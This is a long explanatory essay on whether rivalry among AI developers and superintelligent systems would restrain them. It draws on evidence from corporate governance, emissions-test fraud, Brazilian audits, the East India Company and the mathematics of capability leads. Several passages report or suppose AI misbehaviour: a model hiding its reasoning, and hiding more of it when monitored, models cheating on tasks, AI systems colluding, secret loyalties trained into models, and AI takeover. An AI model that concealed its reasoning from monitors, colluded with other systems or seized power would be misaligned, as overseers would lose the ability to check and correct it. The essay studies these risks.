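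Culture would change too. Harmful ideas have so far needed human followers, and a movement that destroyed its followers would eventually run out of them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, which would remove this limit.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these institutions would correct one another. If people lost their jobs, governments could tax AI companies and share out the money. They argue that people would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government. In the worst case, people would be unable to afford the land and energy they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

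*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because advanced computer chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and mass unemployment or political upheaval could disrupt their production long before machines could take it over. A disruption would give people a chance to change course, though it might be violent, and the same competitive pressures could return afterwards.

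Asking trustworthy AI advisers how to keep control wouldn't always help people do it. The two developers in the earlier example could both see that they would do better if both were careful, and each still had a reason to hurry. Advisers would be more useful if they could help people negotiate agreements and check that everyone was keeping them.

### Who judges the competition

Whether competition protects people depends on what the competitors are trying to win and who decides the winner. For example, the sales experiment could be changed so that buyers who discover a lie return the goods, which cancels the sale. If a false claim raises the number of buyers from 50 to 56 in every 100 shoppers, lying is then more profitable only if fewer than 6 of those 56 buyers, or about 11 per cent, discover it. If handling each return also costs the seller as much as the profit on a sale, the limit falls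 to about 5 per cent. Above that limit, honest sellers earn more than dishonest ones, even though competition is as strong as before.

Developers compete mainly for customers and investors, who can see what a model can do much more easily than whether it is safe. Better tests could change this, but some evidence is becoming harder to obtain. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of bad intentions. Hindustan Times reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can fill this written reasoning with irrelevant text while it works out the answer. In tests of whether it would take destructive actions, it hid much of its thinking, and it hid the most when it knew somebody was monitoring it.

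OpenAI is trying to reward a model first for completing a task, then separately for telling the truth about how it did so, even if it cheated. The company says the resulting confessions are overwhelmingly truthful. If customers or regulators could rely on them, they could judge a model's conduct much more easily.

The judges also need the power to punish the harm they find. Customers have this power as long as companies need their money, and voters have it as long as governments need their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could take this power away, and that people might then see the harm clearly but be unable to do anything about it.

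Amodei cites commercial aviation as proof that a competitive industry can have a strong safety culture. Airlines compete fiercely on price, but a crash is hard to hide, independent investigators publish its causes, and regulators can ground the aircraft. He bases his proposal for testing AI models on the US aviation regulator. But aviation became safe partly by learning from accidents, and no air crash has threatened regulators' ability to ground other planes.

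## How much of the restraint on corporations comes from rivalry

Airlines have rivals of similar size, a regulator, and pilots who can refuse to fly an aircraft they think is unsafe, so the safety of flying can't show which restraint matters most. If rivalry alone restrains corporations, competing superintelligent AI systems might restrain one another too. But rivalry may work only between rough equals, only under an authority such as a court or regulator, or only because companies consist of people. If so, someone would have to supply whichever condition the AI systems lacked.

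Economists have studied some of these restraints separately, by finding places where one of them changed and the rest stayed much the same.

### Competition and idle managers

Managers who run a company badly risk a hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires enough shares to take control against their wishes and usually replaces them. From the mid-1980s, many US states made this harder by passing business combination laws, which typically force a buyer whose stake passes a certain size to wait three to five years before merging with the company or buying its main assets. *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2010) compared how firms performed before and after the laws. It found that firms with few competitors became significantly less profitable, while firms in competitive industries showed no significant change.

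Giroud and Mueller conclude that managers with little to fear from either takeovers or competitors put in less effort and let wages and other costs rise. This evidence suggests that rivalry kept managers working hard, and so kept them from wasting shareholders' money, after the threat of takeover had weakened. But few people worry that a superintelligence will be lazy, and the evidence does not show that rivalry keeps corporations from harming outsiders.

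Later research has also cast doubt on studies that rely on these laws. A company can defend itself with a "poison pill", a plan to issue extra shares to everyone except the bidder, which makes a takeover ruinously expensive. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, approved the device in 1985, and a board can adopt one after a bid arrives. Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, argues that state laws therefore added little protection. He reanalysed their effects with newer statistical methods and found little evidence that they had changed how firms behaved. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, show that a law's effect depends on a firm's existing defences and on court decisions, but according to Baker they still think the laws gave firms some extra protection.

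Researchers who test many outcomes against the same laws are also likely to find some patterns by chance. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) counted 114 outcomes that researchers had tested against business combination laws. The researchers had reported 73 significant effects, but only 28 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 114 tests would produce five or six false positives on average even if the laws had done nothing. The correction is strict and will reject some real effects too. Giroud and Mueller may well be right about competition, but their result depends on the laws having made takeovers less likely, and that is now in dispute.

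*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) examines misconduct more directly. It reports that firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety, had lower injury rates, and tended to tie executives' pay to environmental and social goals. Firms that misbehaved lost ground in the market afterward, but the loss was significant only where they faced competitive pressure. This suggests that competition adds to the penalty for misconduct.

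### Competition and lenient inspectors

Customers punish only the misconduct they dislike, and sometimes they want a firm to break the rules for them. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied vehicle emissions tests in New York State, which private garages, dealers and petrol stations carry out under licence. The state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since garages can't undercut each other, they can compete by passing cars that should fail. For example, an inspector can erase a car's stored fault codes shortly before the test.

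The fee matters much less to a garage than the repair work a loyal customer brings. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost its owner over $2,200 a year, and a garage typically keeps about half of such a bill as gross profit. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. For each facility, they counted the others within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. On average 93 per cent of cars passed, and each additional nearby competitor raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, which means that about one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The estimate rose slightly when they allowed for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

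To check whether nearby garages were simply learning tricks from one another, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 facilities that test only the vehicles of an organisation such as a police department or a university, and so have no customers to lose. These didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. It increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones, presumably because new garages had few regular customers and a high risk of going out of business.

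Competition was a cause of the cheating, but probably not the main one. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. The average garage had only 1.6 competitors within two blocks. If each competitor accounted for one car in a hundred, together they would explain very little of that cheating. Drivers can go further than two blocks, though, so the study doesn't measure all the competition a garage faces.

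New York's motor vehicle department did police the garages. In 2010 it made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The 175 revocations and suspensions equal about 1.5 per cent of the facilities in the study. If every garage faced the same risk, the deterrence condition implies that a penalty would have to cost a garage roughly 65 times what it gained by cheating. Cheats presumably faced a higher risk than honest garages, but it was evidently low enough for many of them to accept.

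The human staff didn't prevent the cheating either. Garages pay inspectors by the hour, and undercover investigators have seldom found them taking bribes, so most had little to gain personally from passing a dirty car. Yet Bennett and colleagues cite an earlier study that found inspectors who changed jobs soon matched the pass rate of their new garage. This suggests that staff adapt easily to their employer's ordinary misconduct. It hardly tests Arbital's claim that employees would balk at a plan that ended in their own deaths, because the harm from one dirty car is small and falls on strangers.

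People are more useful as informants. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees had exposed about 17 per cent of them and the US securities regulator about 7 per cent. Employees know more than a regulator does, but they depend on the company for their living, and most of the employees who were named as whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs or had their duties changed.

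Human feelings play a larger part in a theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2022), which examines when markets with many small firms lead to misconduct. In the model, these markets are not vulnerable if choosing to do wrong provokes an emotional response, or if firms react to new competitors by specialising, since a firm with its own niche has less reason to match what the others do. An AI system might not have the emotional response unless its developers trained something equivalent into it. Specialising might also be hard for many copies of similar models.

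### Elections and auditors

Politicians compete for votes as firms compete for customers, and term limits show how they behave when that competition stops. Brazilian mayors can serve at most two consecutive terms. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, compared 270 first-term mayors, who could run again, with 206 second-term mayors, who could not. They used reports from federal auditors, who since 2003 had picked towns by public lottery and checked how each had spent its federal money. In one town, the auditors found that officials had posted calls for bids to supply school lunches one hour before the deadline, and the only firm to reply in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

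Fraud of this kind accounted for 5.5 per cent of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors, so the prospect of another election seems to have cut corruption by about a quarter. The gap widened to 2.7 percentage points when Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences between the mayors and between the towns.

Towns that re-elect their mayors might still differ from other towns in ways nobody measured, so Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the sitting mayor had barely won with towns where the mayor had barely lost. Luck largely decides such close contests. In this comparison the estimated gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, though with only 328 towns some of these estimates were imprecise. Second-term mayors might also steal more because they have had longer to learn how, but they stole more even than first-term mayors with earlier experience in local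 politics.

The effect of elections depended on other institutions. Where a town had local media or a public prosecutor, first-term and second-term mayors differed little. Without local media, the gap was about 9 points. Fear of exposure or prosecution probably already deterred much of the misconduct that an election would otherwise have deterred. The prospect of re-election also made no clear difference to mismanagement that voters had little chance of noticing, such as spending health grants on teachers' salaries.

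Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, later measured the effect of the audits themselves. Because towns were chosen by lottery, some were audited more than once, and the study compared these with towns facing their first audit. Corruption was 8 per cent lower in the previously audited towns. A past audit also raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20 per cent. News of audits spread too, and in towns with local media, corruption fell by 7.5 per cent for each additional neighbouring town audited.

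An audit could reduce corruption by leading voters to remove a dishonest mayor, making mayors fear losing the next election, or encouraging better candidates to come forward. In their 2016 draft, Avis and colleagues built a model to separate these effects and found that 72 per cent of the fall in corruption came from fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, but simpler comparisons in the same study also supported the legal explanation. Every mayor already had political opponents with good reason to expose theft. The belief that auditors might come and prosecutors might follow seems to have changed mayors' behaviour most.

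An enforcer with limited powers prevents only part of the harm. Avis and colleagues cite an experiment in Indonesia in which 24 per cent of the reported spending on village projects was missing. When villages knew they would be audited, the share fell by 8 percentage points, which still left about a sixth of the money missing.

### The East India Company

None of these garages or mayors could have overpowered the authorities that checked them. The English East India Company is the best-known example of a corporation that outgrew most of its rivals. Its royal charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, and for a century and a half it was mainly a trading company with fortified warehouses on the Indian coast.

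At first a stronger power kept the East India Company in check. In 1686 the company went to war with the Mughal empire, which then ruled most of India. The Mughals seized its trading posts and besieged Bombay, and in 1690 the company had to pay a large fine and ask the emperor's pardon. After the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, the empire broke up into states that fought one another, and the company no longer faced an opponent of that size.

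In 1757 an East India Company officer, Robert Clive, led about 3,000 men against the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. The Bengal army was perhaps fifteen times as large, but most of it never fought, because its commander Mir Jafar had agreed to change sides. The company made him ruler, and he gave Clive a personal present of £234,000. In 1764 the company defeated the combined forces of the next ruler of Bengal, the neighbouring state of Awadh and the Mughal emperor. A year later the emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes from at least 20 million people.

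The East India Company's commercial rivals also failed to restrain it. The company captured the main French post in Bengal three months before Plassey and defeated a Dutch force there in 1759. Its army grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to about 115,000 in 1782 and more than 150,000 in 1805, most of them Indian. By the 1780s it was far larger than Britain's peacetime army. Mysore and the Marathas, the strongest remaining Indian states, each fought the company to a standstill at least once. They allied against it in 1780, but the company made peace with its opponents separately, and in 1790 the Marathas joined it in a war on Mysore.

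The East India Company's staff often traded for their own profit, took presents from local rulers and ignored orders from London to stop. A letter took about six months to reach Bengal, so the directors waited a year or more for a reply. The company kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which by one contemporary estimate killed a third of the people of Bengal. Warren Hastings, who took charge there in 1772, reported that the company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768.

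Thompson's economic argument implies more restraint than the company showed, because the company meant to stay and farmers who died could no longer pay taxes. But its officials made the decisions, and a young official in Bengal had a fair chance of dying there and otherwise hoped to go home rich within a few years. The company may have had a high discount factor and its officials a low one. A superintelligence that made its own decisions would not have this problem, so having no staff could make it a less destructive ruler in this respect.

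Parliament intervened in the East India Company only when the company ran out of money. In 1772 it could no longer make its yearly payment of £400,000 to the British government, and it asked the government for a loan. In return for £1.4 million, it had to accept the Regulating Act of 1773, sixteen years after the Battle of Plassey. The Act set up a governor-general with a council and a new court in Calcutta, forbade officials to take presents, and required the directors to show ministers their letters from India. William Bolts, a former employee whom the company had expelled from Bengal, had helped to make the case for intervention by publishing a long attack on its government there in 1772.

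Parliament was hardly an impartial regulator of the East India Company. Many members held company shares, and Robert Clive was himself a member. In 1773 the House of Commons investigated Clive's fortune and ended by praising his services to the country. The India Act of 1784 went further, putting the company's political and military decisions under a board of government ministers and declaring that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes and honour. The company nevertheless defeated Mysore in 1799 and took Delhi in 1803, often with the help of royal troops. Supervision from London did more to curb private plunder than to stop conquests from which Britain also gained.

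In 1857, a century after the Battle of Plassey, most of the Indian soldiers in the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied. It was the largest refusal by the company's staff to obey it. British forces put down the rebellion with great brutality, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India from the company to the Crown.

The East India Company could defeat its neighbours one by one, but it depended on the state that had created it, so Parliament never had to fight its army. The company needed Parliament to renew its charter, the navy to protect its ships, and London to buy its tea and lend it money. Its directors and shareholders lived within reach of British courts, and its officers hoped to retire to Britain.

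### Which restraints superintelligences would have

Rivalry is the only restraint that would arise without planning, as long as several developers built superintelligences at about the same time. The evidence from the garages supports the view that rivalry would make things worse, since an AI system could win customers by breaking rules for them. A customer who wants to hide income from the tax authorities, for example, might leave a system that refused to help. The same evidence suggests that the damage from each extra competitor can be small. It is also a reason to watch new developers closely, because they have the fewest customers and the most to gain from leniency.

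Someone would have to build a referee, and Brin's and Naam's hopes depend on one more than they acknowledge. Brin wants AI systems to expose one another for rewards, which would supply something like Brazil's auditors and local media. But the Brazilian results suggest that exposure matters most when a prosecutor may act on it. AI systems might make excellent auditors, since they could check far more transactions than a team of ten or fifteen people visiting a town for a week or two, but someone would still have to enforce the penalty.

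The East India Company's history suggests that an enforcer doesn't need the larger army if it controls something the offender can't replace. For an AI system, this might be electricity, chips or the right to operate. This is close to Thompson's first case, in which people can still punish the system. Salib and Goldstein's courts could use the same means. These means would not work on a self-sufficient system, but the company never became independent of London in that way, although it had a century to do so.

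A government would also have less time to set up a referee. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than people would do sixteen years of planning, the interval between Plassey and the Regulating Act, in about six days, though building anything comparable to an army would take it longer. A government that waited for a crisis, as Britain did, might find that the system no longer needed its permission. The evidence therefore favours creating the referee while AI systems still depend on people for hardware and power.

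Human staff would disappear as AI systems took over their work. Losing them would matter more for plans that most people would refuse to join than for everyday misconduct, which staff often go along with. Developers could try to train AI systems to refuse such plans and report them, and a well-trained system would have no salary to lose by speaking up. But if a company ran on thousands of copies of one model, a flaw in the training would affect them all. Human employees vary more, and only one of them has to speak up, as William Bolts did about the East India Company.

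The East India Company's history supports Arbital's argument in one way and weakens it in another. The company's officers were no cleverer than the people they conquered, so a balance of power can break without a gap in intelligence when opponents are divided and some will change sides. But the outcome also depended on a stronger state outside the contest, and no such state would remain if a superintelligence outgrew every government as well as every rival.

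Rough equality of strength has a mixed record as a restraint. The Mughal empire held the East India Company back by being much stronger. Mysore and the Marathas were closer to the company in strength, and they held it off only for a time. Equality did even less for air quality in New York, where garages of similar size competed and still cheated. It seems to slow conquest better than it prevents ordinary misconduct, and conquest is what most worries people about superintelligence. Nobody arranged the equality among human firms, which persists partly because companies become harder to manage as they grow and partly because competition authorities sometimes block mergers. AI systems that could copy themselves might grow much more easily.

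## Whether one system could outgrow all its rivals

An AI system that could do AI research might outgrow its rivals by improving itself as well as copying itself, because each improvement would help it find the next. The developer with the best system would then also have the best researchers, and a lead of a few months might become too large for any rival to close. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, although two researchers at METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, complain that people define the term in very different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says that this hasn't happened yet and is not inevitable.

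In a 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that software developers already need AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, and she expects auditors, police and armies to become dependent on it too. If one company got far enough ahead, no other AI system could defend people against that company's. In her words, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company had trained the system to obey its chief executive, she writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government.

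### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, when no AI system could hold a conversation for long, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one system could outgrow all its rivals. Yudkowsky thought an AI system might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson expected many systems to advance together, each learning from the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) republished their blog posts, in which "foom" means a sudden burst of self-improvement.

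Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and said the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart set out a plan for computer tools that would improve one another, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand professionals. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few great insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

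Yudkowsky replied that the human brain did lead to a takeover, and that it differed from Engelbart's project mainly in how quickly each one's output fed into its next round of work. Engelbart's tools do not seem to have made his team much better at improving them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the underlying theory. Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be wider if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be narrower if firms need inputs from one another, share technical standards, or cannot keep their methods secret. He noted that one form of life seems to have eliminated every other, whereas farming and industry spread more evenly, mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added some of his own, so the two differed mostly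 over how much each factor would matter for AI.

Language model development has so far fit Hanson's picture better. In 2017, Google researchers published the design behind nearly all of these models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Engineers move between companies, the companies buy chips from the same few suppliers, and a developer can train a model partly on the output of a rival's model. But people did most of the research in those years, so the process that worried Yudkowsky had barely begun.

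### How a gap in months becomes a gap in ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a developer two months ahead of its rival leads by about 2.3 points.

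If AI made research ten times as fast for both developers, the same two months would amount to about 23 points. The industry took nearly two and a half years to improve by roughly that much, from GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023, to GPT-5.

The gap widens while only the leader has the faster research. Suppose that research speeds up tenfold when a developer's system reaches 170 points, and that the leader gets there when its rival, two months behind, is at 167.7. Over the next two months the leader gains 23.3 points and reaches 193.3, while the rival gains 2.3 and reaches 170. Both then move at the same speed, so the gap stays at 23.3. In general, if the rival follows the leader's path two months later, the gap in points equals the number of points the leader gained in the last two months. The leader therefore pulls further ahead in points as long as its research keeps accelerating,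 even though the rival stays two months behind.

The gap closes again if progress stalls. Like Ord, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* predicts that any acceleration will eventually end. If the leader in the example reached a limit after six months of fast research, its rival would reach the same limit two months later, so the leader would have held its full lead for only about four months. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to act before the gap closed, by stopping its rival or by taking something the rival could not take back.

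The example assumes the rival learns nothing from the leader. A rival that could copy each advance within a week would never be more than about 2.7 points behind, even at ten times the present speed. Theft could close the gap completely. The AI researcher Paul Christiano says the leading companies' security is too weak, and that a very powerful model might well leak or be stolen if its developer delayed releasing it for safety reasons (interview summarised by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The example also ignores suppliers, who could keep rivals close by selling chips to both, or help the leader by selling it more.

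It also assumes that points on the index correspond to power, which is doubtful. GPT-5 did not enable OpenAI to overpower companies whose models were only as good as GPT-4. Another 23 points might bring much more power than the last 23 did, particularly if they made a system better than the best human scientists or hackers, but the index can't show this in advance.

### How close the developers are

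The table lists each time one company took the lead from another between March 2023 and the start of August 2026, based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Lead taken | Company | Model | Score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 352 |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 40 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 72 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 84 |
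| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 | 200 |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 16 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | 216 |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 23 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 180 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Still ahead at the start of August |

The lead changed hands nine times in a little over three years. OpenAI usually held it for months at a time, but no other company held it for even three months until 2026. Some of the changes may be noise, since Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points and each score has a margin of error of several points.

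In early August 2026, OpenAI's best model was less than a point below Anthropic's, but Google DeepMind's was about 8 points below, a gap equal to nearly seven months of progress at the current rate. Cotra says the three companies have been within a few months of one another over the last couple of years, which is about right for most of that period.

Models that anyone can download lag the leaders by varying amounts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, scored 139.7, a level OpenAI's o1 had passed five weeks earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind in November 2025, and Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind in July 2026. Naam counts such models as a safeguard against concentrated power. At the present pace, a four-month lag amounts to about 5 points. If research ran ten times faster, the same lag would amount to 47 points, and a downloadable model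 would offer much weaker protection.

All these comparisons use released models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. If companies hold back models for different lengths of time, the gaps between their private models could be much larger or smaller than the public scores suggest.

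### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

METR's visit to Anthropic produced the most detailed evidence so far. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked there from mid-August to late October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Their best guess was that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but they considered this very uncertain.

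If two developers both doubled their speed, a two-month lead would amount to about 4.7 points instead of 2.3. METR studied only Anthropic, so nobody outside the other companies knows whether those companies have sped up as much.

The estimate may also be too high. METR acknowledged that the tests cover easily checked tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow during its comparison period. It gave little weight to Anthropic employees' guess that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a separate review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic also estimated that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent in February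 2026 to 26 per cent in August, but it relied on ratings by its own models.

Public data show steadier progress, with Epoch AI's index rising in a straight line since September 2024. The index sped up earlier that year, but Epoch AI links this to the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rather than to AI doing research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will keep looking more like a straight line than a runaway curve, because adding computing power and AI agents to a problem produces more waste and repetition. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that this reading was defensible for released models but fails once Anthropic's internal models are included.

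Outsiders cannot fully check who is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, company co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He may be right that publishing them would intensify the race. But Hanson expected competitors to stay close together mainly because of leaks, which are likely to become rarer as the methods become more valuable.

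*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models whether this feedback can sustain itself. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 per cent. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it. If the strength is 0.5, a 1 per cent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further 0.5 per cent, which brings another 0.25 per cent, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 per cent, which is twice the initial improvement. The loop sustains itself only if its strength is at least 1, so that each improvement brings another at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation with existing data that the loops are not yet that strong, though they seem to be getting stronger.

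This is consistent with what METR found, since a loop that returned half of each improvement would double the rate of progress. But a leader could get far ahead even without a runaway process. A loop that returned nine-tenths of each improvement would still fall short of sustaining itself, yet it would multiply the rate of progress by 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, as in the earlier example. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI does the research itself, better AI could speed up research more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down.

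Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, takes the possibility of a tenfold speed-up seriously. In the podcast interview, he said that ten years of AI progress could happen in one. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers did not slow down. In the second of his Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026, he said he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two-thirds in two months. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports one of his reasons. On a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, the share that AI systems did acceptably had risen in a year from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent.

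Christiano also made a forecast in the lecture, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He thinks that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that think far faster than people and outperform the best humans at everything. He expects progress to slow eventually but sees no evidence that it will within those four years.

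Christiano stresses that any probability he gives for an AI takeover is a subjective opinion, because there is no model or set of similar cases to work from. His forecasts of speed deserve similar caution because the data behind them are only months old. The forecasts also concern AI systems overpowering people, which could happen whether one developer was far ahead or several were level. His claim most relevant to the question of a single winner is the tenfold speed-up, which would make every existing lead ten times as large in points unless the followers found a way to copy.

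### When balances between states failed

States have been trying to stop a leader from pulling away for much longer than AI developers have. In the fourth century BC, seven large states were fighting over what is now China. From 356 BC one of them, Qin, rebuilt its government for war, registering households, conscripting farmers and promoting soldiers for success in battle. Its neighbours formed several alliances against it, but Qin bribed or frightened their members into leaving. In 284 BC some of its rivals joined Qin in crushing Qi, the state best placed to resist it. Qin conquered its six rivals one by one between 230 and 221 BC, while Qi stood aside until it was the only one left.

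Rome rose in a similar way. Between 202 and 168 BC it defeated Carthage, the Seleucid empire and Macedon, each time with help from smaller powers that feared a neighbour more than they feared Rome.

Each conquest also makes the next one easier. Suppose a state with a strength of 1.5 faces six rivals with a strength of 1 each. Together the rivals are four times as strong as the state. If it absorbs one rival and gains all its strength, the totals are 2.5 against 5. After a second conquest they are 3.5 against 4, and after a third the leader is stronger than all the remaining rivals combined, by 4.5 to 3. The rivals therefore need to unite early, when the leader looks least dangerous and each of them has most reason to let the others do the fighting. An AI system that could take over a rival's chips would grow in the same way, and probably much faster than a state that conquers territory.

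Other balances of power recovered because rivals had time to copy the leader. Napoleon took about half of Prussia's territory in 1807 but did not abolish the state. Prussia rebuilt its army, partly on the French model, and helped defeat him six years later.

The United States had a more striking lead from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It had few bombs at first, and Americans did not want another war. Meanwhile, Soviet spies obtained the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. A company or an AI system with a similar lead might show the same restraint, but its rivals would probably have much less than four years to catch up.

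### Keeping rivals level

Cotra considers whether governments could ensure that several companies always have equally capable AI. She thinks this would be hard to engineer precisely, and that a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally.

Such a rule could work well in the earlier example. If the rival could rent the leader's model as soon as it reached 170 points, research would speed up for both at once, and the gap would stay at 2.3 points instead of growing to 23.3. But at ten times the present speed, 2.3 points is six days of progress, so the leader could pause to test its system for less than a week without falling behind, instead of two months. Because a lead gives a company both power over others and time to be careful, a rule that limits the lead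 reduces both.

The rule would have other limits. Criminals could buy access to a new model too, unless the company screened its customers, and screening would give it an excuse to turn away competitors. The company could also keep competitors out by charging a high enough price. A rival with far fewer chips than the leader could not run as many copies of the model, so its research would still be slower.

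Cotra's other proposal is meant to make it less dangerous if one company gets ahead. Companies would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and adopt internal controls that made it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to train a secret loyalty into a model. She notes that a third party would have to verify compliance with both rules. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that inspectors can get extensive access at a willing company, but that the company will want to decide what they publish. That would have to change before outsiders could rely on the findings.

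Hanson's list of factors includes an older idea, that competitors who own large shares in one another would mind less if another won. Such shareholdings would also reduce the temptation to race. In the earlier race between two developers, one that hurried alone could expect 72 and its careful rival 18, while each could expect 50 if both were careful. If each owned 41 per cent of the other, hurrying alone would bring 0.59 × 72 + 0.41 × 18, or just under 50, so neither would gain by it. Competition authorities would have good reason to object, because companies with such large stakes in each other would also have less reason to undercut each other or expose each other's misconduct.

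If all developers slowed down together, the capability gap between the leader and its rivals would narrow, but the leader would be just as many months ahead. At half the speed, a two-month lead is worth half as many points, and the leader can still pause for two months before its rival catches up. This argument for a joint slowdown does not depend on how hard AI is to align. The slowdown would require all the leading developers to take part. It would also require much better security, since a developer that slowed down while its best model was easy to steal might lose its lead to whoever stole it.

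## Whether rival systems would oppose one another or combine

Keeping several developers evenly matched would restrain their AI systems only if the systems stayed rivals, and companies that are supposed to compete sometimes collude. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel that coordinated their prices. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, recount the case and write that collusion tends to last when a few firms deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others are doing, and can punish any that cheat, and when newcomers find it hard to enter the market and outsiders watch it only loosely. A handful of very capable AI systems could meet most of these conditions.

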